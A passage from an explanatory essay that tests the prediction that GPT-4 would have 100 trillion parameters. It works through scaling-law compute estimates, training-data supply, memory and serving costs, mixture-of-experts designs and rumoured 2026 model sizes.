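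*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reached a very different figure by applying an older scaling law to the prediction error that OpenAI plotted in its technical report. It estimated about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. OpenAI had measured the error on computer code, and the calculation assumes that it is comparable to the error on ordinary language. Code is generally easier to predict than prose, so this assumption would make GPT-4 look larger than it was, and the leak is better evidence despite its faults.

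### The size of the error

Feldman's figure was about 55 times too high if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, 100 times too high if Semafor was right, and nearly six times too high even if the estimate of 17 trillion is correct. Feldman's forecast implied that GPT-4 would be 571 times as large as GPT-3, but the actual increase was probably about tenfold.

The graphics can be corrected in the same way. When the areas of two circles stand for two quantities, their widths differ by the square root of the ratio:

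100 trillion parameters: √571 ≈ 24

1.8 trillion parameters: √10.3 ≈ 3.2

GPT-4's circle should have been about 3 times as wide as GPT-3's, not 24 times. If the circles showed only active parameters, GPT-4's would be about a quarter wider than GPT-3's.

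## Could a model with 100 trillion parameters have been trained, then or since?

By March 2023, OpenAI could probably have trained some kind of model with 100 trillion parameters, but not one worth its cost. The cost depends heavily on the amount of training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI study, used the same rule of thumb that fits the leaked GPT-4 figures:

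Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A dense model with 100 trillion parameters therefore needs 6 × 10¹⁴ operations for every token of training text.

### Three training budgets

With only GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, as Fridman's cost estimate in effect assumed, the model would need:

6 × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about eight times GPT-4's reported compute. The cluster of 25,000 A100 chips described in the leak would have needed a little over two years to train the model, and the training would have cost about $530 million at GPT-4's reported cost per operation. That was a huge sum for one model, but a possible one for OpenAI, in which Microsoft was investing $10 billion.

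Kaplan and colleagues recommended adding some text as models grow, though not much. They found that the best model size for a given budget rises as compute to the power 0.73. Turned around, this means that compute rises as model size to the power 1/0.73, or about 1.37. Scaling up from GPT-3 gives:

571^1.37 × 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The model would then train on about 3 trillion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' own fitted constant gives a lower result, about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because GPT-3 had fewer parameters and was trained on more text than their law recommended for the compute it used.

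Neither figure is very reliable. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters in its main experiments, and it predicted that its formulas would fail at or before roughly 1 trillion, give or take a factor of ten. With unlimited text, the formulas give a model of 100 trillion parameters a prediction error of about 1.0 on the paper's scale. But no model can predict language perfectly, and the paper guessed that the lowest possible error might be around 1.7.

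Seven months after Feldman's interview, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported that models needed far more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues had measured short training runs. Training usually changes the parameters in smaller and smaller steps, and a model does worse if measured before the steps have become small. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

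Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. On a large set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60% and GPT-3 43.9%.

Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 trillion parameters needs:

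Tokens: 20 × 100 trillion = 2,000 trillion

Compute: 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

| Rule for the amount of text | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's reported compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 8 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, scaled up from GPT-3 | about 3 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 87 |
| Chinchilla's ratio | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 56,000 |

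GPT-4's reported cluster would have needed some 14,000 years to train a 100-trillion-parameter model on the amount of data that Hoffmann and colleagues' results call for. That estimate is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in their experiments had about 16 billion parameters and their published projections stop at 10 trillion. But they saw signs that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. If so, justifying 100 trillion parameters would take even more computation.

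The cheapest option would have bought very little. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for prediction error L, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the error that no model can avoid. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more training text.

| Model | Error due to limited size | Error due to limited text | Total predicted error |
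|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 100 trillion parameters, GPT-3's amount of text | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The difference between the last two is too small to say which would be better, but the 100-trillion-parameter model would need about 300 times Chinchilla's compute. Only a small part of GPT-3's error was due to its size, so even an infinitely large model could have removed only that part.

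### Too little text

To train a 100-trillion-parameter model properly, OpenAI would have needed more text than it could have found. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study for Epoch AI, estimated the supply at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The estimate was based on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the average amount of text on a page.

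Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models noticeably worse. But a model can learn more by training on the same text several times. Allowing for both, they put the effective supply at about 400 trillion tokens, a fifth of what the 100-trillion-parameter model would need. At Chinchilla's ratio, that is enough for a dense model with about 20 trillion parameters.

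Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. With unfiltered text, the total is 2,160 trillion, so OpenAI would have had to use nearly all of it, regardless of quality. A broader estimate, which includes material that search engines do not list, is 3,100 trillion tokens of text. They thought AI-generated text might help when human text runs short, but the shortfall would have been about 1,600 trillion tokens, over 100 times GPT-4's reported training text.

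### Memory and running costs

Storing the model would have been easier than training it. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) calculates that 100 trillion parameters take up at least 200 terabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Training takes several times as much memory. A common method keeps five numbers for each parameter: its 16-bit value, a 16-bit gradient showing which way to adjust it, a more precise 32-bit copy, and two 32-bit running averages based on earlier gradients.

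2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 terabytes in all

Cerebras had allowed slightly more memory, 20 bytes per parameter. At 16 bytes, the model would need 1,600 terabytes, enough to fill 20,000 A100 chips of the larger, 80-gigabyte type. GPT-4's reported cluster could just about have held the model, with little room for the intermediate results of each calculation.

Running the model would have been a bigger problem for OpenAI, which sells access to its models. The dense model would have needed 200 trillion operations for each token it produced, about 360 times as many as GPT-4 if the leak is right. If OpenAI had raised its price of six cents per thousand tokens in proportion, an answer of about 800 words would have cost around $21.

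### What about a mixture of experts?

Feldman never said that GPT-4 would be dense, and his number looks much less far-fetched for a mixture of experts. *Switch Transformers* (2021) had already described one from Google with 1.6 trillion parameters. In October 2021, two months after the Wired article, *M6-10T* (2021) described a model from Alibaba with 10 trillion parameters, trained in 10 days on 512 graphics chips. The largest models had grown about sixfold in nine months, so 100 trillion by 2023 could have seemed like a reasonable next step.

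However, 512 chips can't do much computation in 10 days. Even if all of them had been A100s running at full theoretical speed, they would have performed about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, less than half of GPT-3's training compute, for a model with 57 times as many parameters. A model can have many parameters and still take little compute to train if each token uses only a small part of it.

OpenAI could have done the same with GPT-4. Going by the leaked design, it would have needed about 900 experts in each layer instead of 16:

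(100 trillion − 55 billion) ÷ 111 billion ≈ 900

With two experts still handling each token, the active parameters and the training compute would have stayed almost the same, but the training text would have been divided among many more experts. In the reported GPT-4, each expert processes an average of about 1.6 trillion of the 13 trillion tokens, or 15 for each of its parameters. With 900 experts, each would process only 29 billion, about one for every four parameters, so most of the added parameters would have learned little. Hoffmann and colleagues also cited research suggesting that the advantage of such designs shrinks as models become very large, though they thought that research might have underestimated the benefit because it held the amount of text fixed.

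In 2021, engineers ran a system with 100 trillion parameters, but it was a recommender system, not a language model. Recommender systems choose which videos to show each user, and Persia, which Lian and colleagues developed at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trains them. A recommender system of this kind keeps a large table with a short row of numbers for each user, video and other item. To make a recommendation, it looks up the few rows it needs and passes them to a neural network. The table can hold more than 99.99% of the parameters, and enlarging it adds almost no computation. At that share, the neural network in a system of 100 trillion parameters has fewer than 10 billion, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3.

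A row about one user is useful only when the system deals with that user, so these parameters are closer to entries in a database than to the parameters of a dense model like GPT-3. Kuaishou's engineers also ran the 100-trillion version to test the system's capacity, not to offer a finished product. BaGuaLu, a Chinese supercomputing project, reported capacity on a similar scale for mixtures of experts, but being able to hold a model that large does not necessarily mean being able to train it well.

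Less than three months after Feldman's remark, Lian and colleagues wrote of recommender systems that "the era of 100 trillion parameters is just around the corner". The number was plausible in their field, but that did not make it plausible for language models.

### Closer guesses before the release

Outsiders could make much better guesses than Feldman's without knowing OpenAI's plans in detail. In April 2022, Romero guessed that GPT-4 would have 175 billion to 280 billion parameters. If the leak is right, the top of his range exactly matches the number of parameters active for each token, while the total is six to ten times higher than he expected. In that case, he was about right on how much computation each token would need, but he did not foresee how many parameters would not be used for each token.

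The Chinchilla result would have led to a similar answer. At a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-4's reported compute gives a dense model with about 420 billion parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the compute in advance, but a forecaster could have tried a range of amounts. To get 100 trillion parameters, the forecaster would have had to assume 56,000 times the reported compute.

### Model sizes since GPT-4

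After GPT-4, models at first became smaller. Erdil's estimate for one of its successors is roughly 225 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues had pointed out that a smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one and costs less to run. Altman's comparison of parameter counts with processor gigahertz fits this period well, since models were improving while their parameter counts, which people had used to rank them, went down.

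It fits 2026 less well, because total parameter counts have been rising again. In August 2026, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article on the Chinese business news site 钛媒体, gave 3.5 trillion parameters for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Qwen 3.8 would be about twice the reported size of GPT-4, which finished training four years earlier.

The sizes of the leading American models are mostly guesswork. 钛媒体 put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at an estimated 8 trillion parameters, but called it an OpenAI model, which makes the figure less credible. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* suggested about 10 trillion for Mythos and 6 trillion to 7 trillion for an OpenAI model known as Spud. The commenter assumed that companies choose sizes to fit their hardware's memory, which is sensible but shows only what sizes are possible on that hardware.

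By that standard, much larger models would fit too. The commenter expected Mythos to run on Google's TPUv7 chips, which come in groups of up to 9,216, each chip with 192 gigabytes of memory. A full group has about 1,770 terabytes, and training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 1,600, so memory alone no longer rules out such a model.

Compute still makes a dense model with 100 trillion parameters unattractive. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws with Kaplan, made the same point on social media, according to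 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Even with only GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, a dense model of 100 trillion parameters would need nearly twice that much compute. Kaplan's statement may not apply to Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, however. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the statement as a sign that dangerous models might soon need too little compute for governments to monitor (*backslashN's Shortform*), and someone replied that "most" left room for those two to have used more. The statement also puts little limit on total size. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ operations are enough for about 900 billion active parameters, and a mixture of experts could have many times more in total.

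More recent rumours about OpenAI's models give a figure of about 10 trillion parameters. On 10 August 2026, 凤凰网 passed on a claim from a leaker on X that GPT-6 Astra had 10 trillion parameters and that a still larger model, Doug, would follow. Three weeks later, 新智元's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026) relayed a different version, in which Doug was the base for Astra and its successor, Bel, had 10 trillion or more parameters. By the end of October, 梦瑶's *OpenAI新模型12万亿参数大怪物曝光* (2026) had reported users' guesses that a model called GPT-6.2 Betelgeuse, possibly Bel under another name, had more than 10 trillion parameters, though the headline gave 12 trillion. Even 12 trillion would be less than an eighth of what Feldman predicted for GPT-4.
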